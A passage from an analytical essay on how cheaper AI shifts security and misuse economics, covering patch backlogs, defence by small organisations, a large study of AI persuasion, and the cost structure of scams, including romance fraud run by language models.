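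A flaw stays dangerous until the user installs the fix. On average, the number of known flaws still open equals the number disclosed each month multiplied by the months it takes to install a fix. If users take two months to install a fix, 490 new flaws a month leave 980 open at any time, and 2,500 a month leave 5,000. To get back to 980, users would have to install each fix in about 12 days. No organisation uses all of this software, but for any part of it, if five times as many flaws are disclosed, users have to install fixes five times as fast to keep the number of open flaws the same.

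Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough when a model can produce a working attack in under two days. Browsers are also among the easier products to update. In the November edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note that phone operating systems and home router software have the same delay between when a fix is published and when it reaches users. They expect more attacks that exploit this delay.

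A cheap model can help a capable defender. When Hugging Face was attacked, it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

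Defences are cheap to copy, as Delangue says, but they protect only the organisations that install them, and small organisations tend to be slow to do so. A small clinic also becomes worth attacking when the gain an attacker needs to break even drops from $10,000 to $770. Cheap capability could therefore make large technology companies safer and small organisations less safe.

This could improve if defence moved to someone who does it well. A clinic whose software updates itself, or whose records are kept by a large hosting company, benefits from better tools without adopting them itself. Over time, models may also remove most of the easy flaws from widely used software. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall, and the data are too recent to settle the question.

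### Persuasion and fraud

Steinhardt's other route to misuse was manipulation by a model that practises on millions of people. The largest test of AI persuasion from 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg and colleagues, supports part of this. Almost 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect.

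The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Technique affected persuasiveness more than model size did. This matters for the cost argument because a propagandist may not have to wait for the best models to become cheap. A smaller model with the right training could already achieve much of the same effect.

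The experiment is weaker evidence about manipulation in ordinary life. Its participants had agreed to hold a conversation, while a propagandist has to get people's attention first. The practical effect of a 51% gain also depends on the starting point. If an ordinary model moves opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale, the improved one moves it by about 9. That might decide a close election if it lasted and reached enough voters, but it doesn't mean the model could persuade anyone of any view.

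Fraud has a clearer measure of success, and scam attempts are already common. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll of Americans published in June, found that 92% of adults reported encountering an attempt at least once a month, and 17% said they had lost money to one at some point. The poll doesn't show how many of these attempts used AI.

When attempts are already common, making each message cheaper adds very little. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages at a cost of $100, and ten people each lose $1,000. Cutting the cost 13-fold saves about $92, while doubling the success rate brings in another $10,000. A more convincing model is therefore worth far more to this fraudster than a cheaper one.

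Price matters much more for frauds that depend on long conversations, such as fake romances, because until recently a person had to conduct each conversation. Two hours of work at $10 an hour costs $20. If a language model uses 20,000 tokens for the same conversation, it costs about 1.4 cents at the average price American businesses paid in September 2026. A gang could run thousands of conversations at once and use people only to handle the payments. If that is happening, the share of adults who lose money should start to rise even if the number of daily attempts doesn't.
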